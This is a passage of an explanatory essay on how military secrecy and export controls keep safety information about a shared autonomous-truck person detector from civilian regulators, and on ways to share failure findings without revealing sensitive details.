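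Even so, a road regulator wouldn't learn much about the supermarket truck from weapons reviews, since an unarmed supply truck probably never had one. The army's hazard list, accident investigations and maintenance records would be much more useful, but they can be just as hard to obtain, for good reason. The more precisely a list describes the conditions in which the truck fails to see people or obstacles, the more it helps both a regulator deciding what to test and an enemy trying to stop a convoy.

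One way round this is to let an assessor with a security clearance read the military records on the regulator's behalf. The assessor could check how the army counted encounters and failures, then report only the totals for each kind of light and weather. But the regulator would have to take these totals on trust, and somebody later injured by a truck would struggle to challenge them in court. It would be better for the assessor to use the secret records to choose civilian tests. If the records show that the detector has trouble with people carrying large boxes, the assessor can include that case in a long list of trials on an ordinary test track. The company can then submit the results openly without anyone revealing which trials the army's records prompted.

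Governments can also publish their methods and keep the results secret. Boulanin and Verbruggen's compendium describes the procedures of nine countries, partly so that others can copy them. States can share results privately too. Belgium's reviewers may rely on tests by other countries, and they must revisit their advice if new information appears. *Article 36 reviews and addressing Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Minor, 2016) goes further and suggests making certain results or processes public, involving independent bodies in enforcement, and reopening reviews automatically when there is new evidence of harm. These proposals are meant to help weapons reviews protect people better in war. A road regulator would benefit only if the published results included failures of parts also used in civilian vehicles.

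### When the supplier doesn't hear about a failure

Secrecy can also endanger civilians on public roads. Suppose the truck company has 2,000 civilian trucks on the road and sells the same detector, with the same weights, to an army. In its safety case, the company claims that the detector detects at most one person in 1,000 too late. The army tests it on 300 soldiers carrying crates in front of their chests and finds that it detected six of them too late. If the company's claim held for such people, the chance of six or more late detections would be less than one in a million. Delivery workers carry boxes in the same way, so the company should restrict its civilian trucks until engineers have fixed the problem.

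If the army classifies the finding, the company may learn of the weakness only when one of its own trucks hits a delivery worker. Few people on an interstate carry crates, so until then all the company's safety performance indicators could be within their limits, and it would unknowingly give the authorities inaccurate reports.

Export controls can have the same effect even when the information isn't classified. Under American rules, giving a foreign citizen technical data about military equipment can count as an export and require a licence, even if both people work in the United States. An engineer who maintains the army's trucks might know about the crates but be unable to tell a foreign colleague who is retraining the civilian detector. Similar restrictions kept design evidence for Euro Hawk from a government that was both an ally and a customer.

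The company and the army can reduce this risk if they agree before the sale on what a failure report will contain. The detector's version, the light, the distance and what the person was carrying would be enough for an engineer to reproduce most failures, and the army could leave out the place, the date and the unit. This works for crates, which are of little military interest, but less well if the army has discovered a cloth pattern that makes people invisible to the detector. Once the company retrains the detector to recognise the pattern and updates 2,000 civilian trucks, anyone who obtains the old and new versions may discover the weakness by comparing them, while the army's trucks are still waiting for the update.
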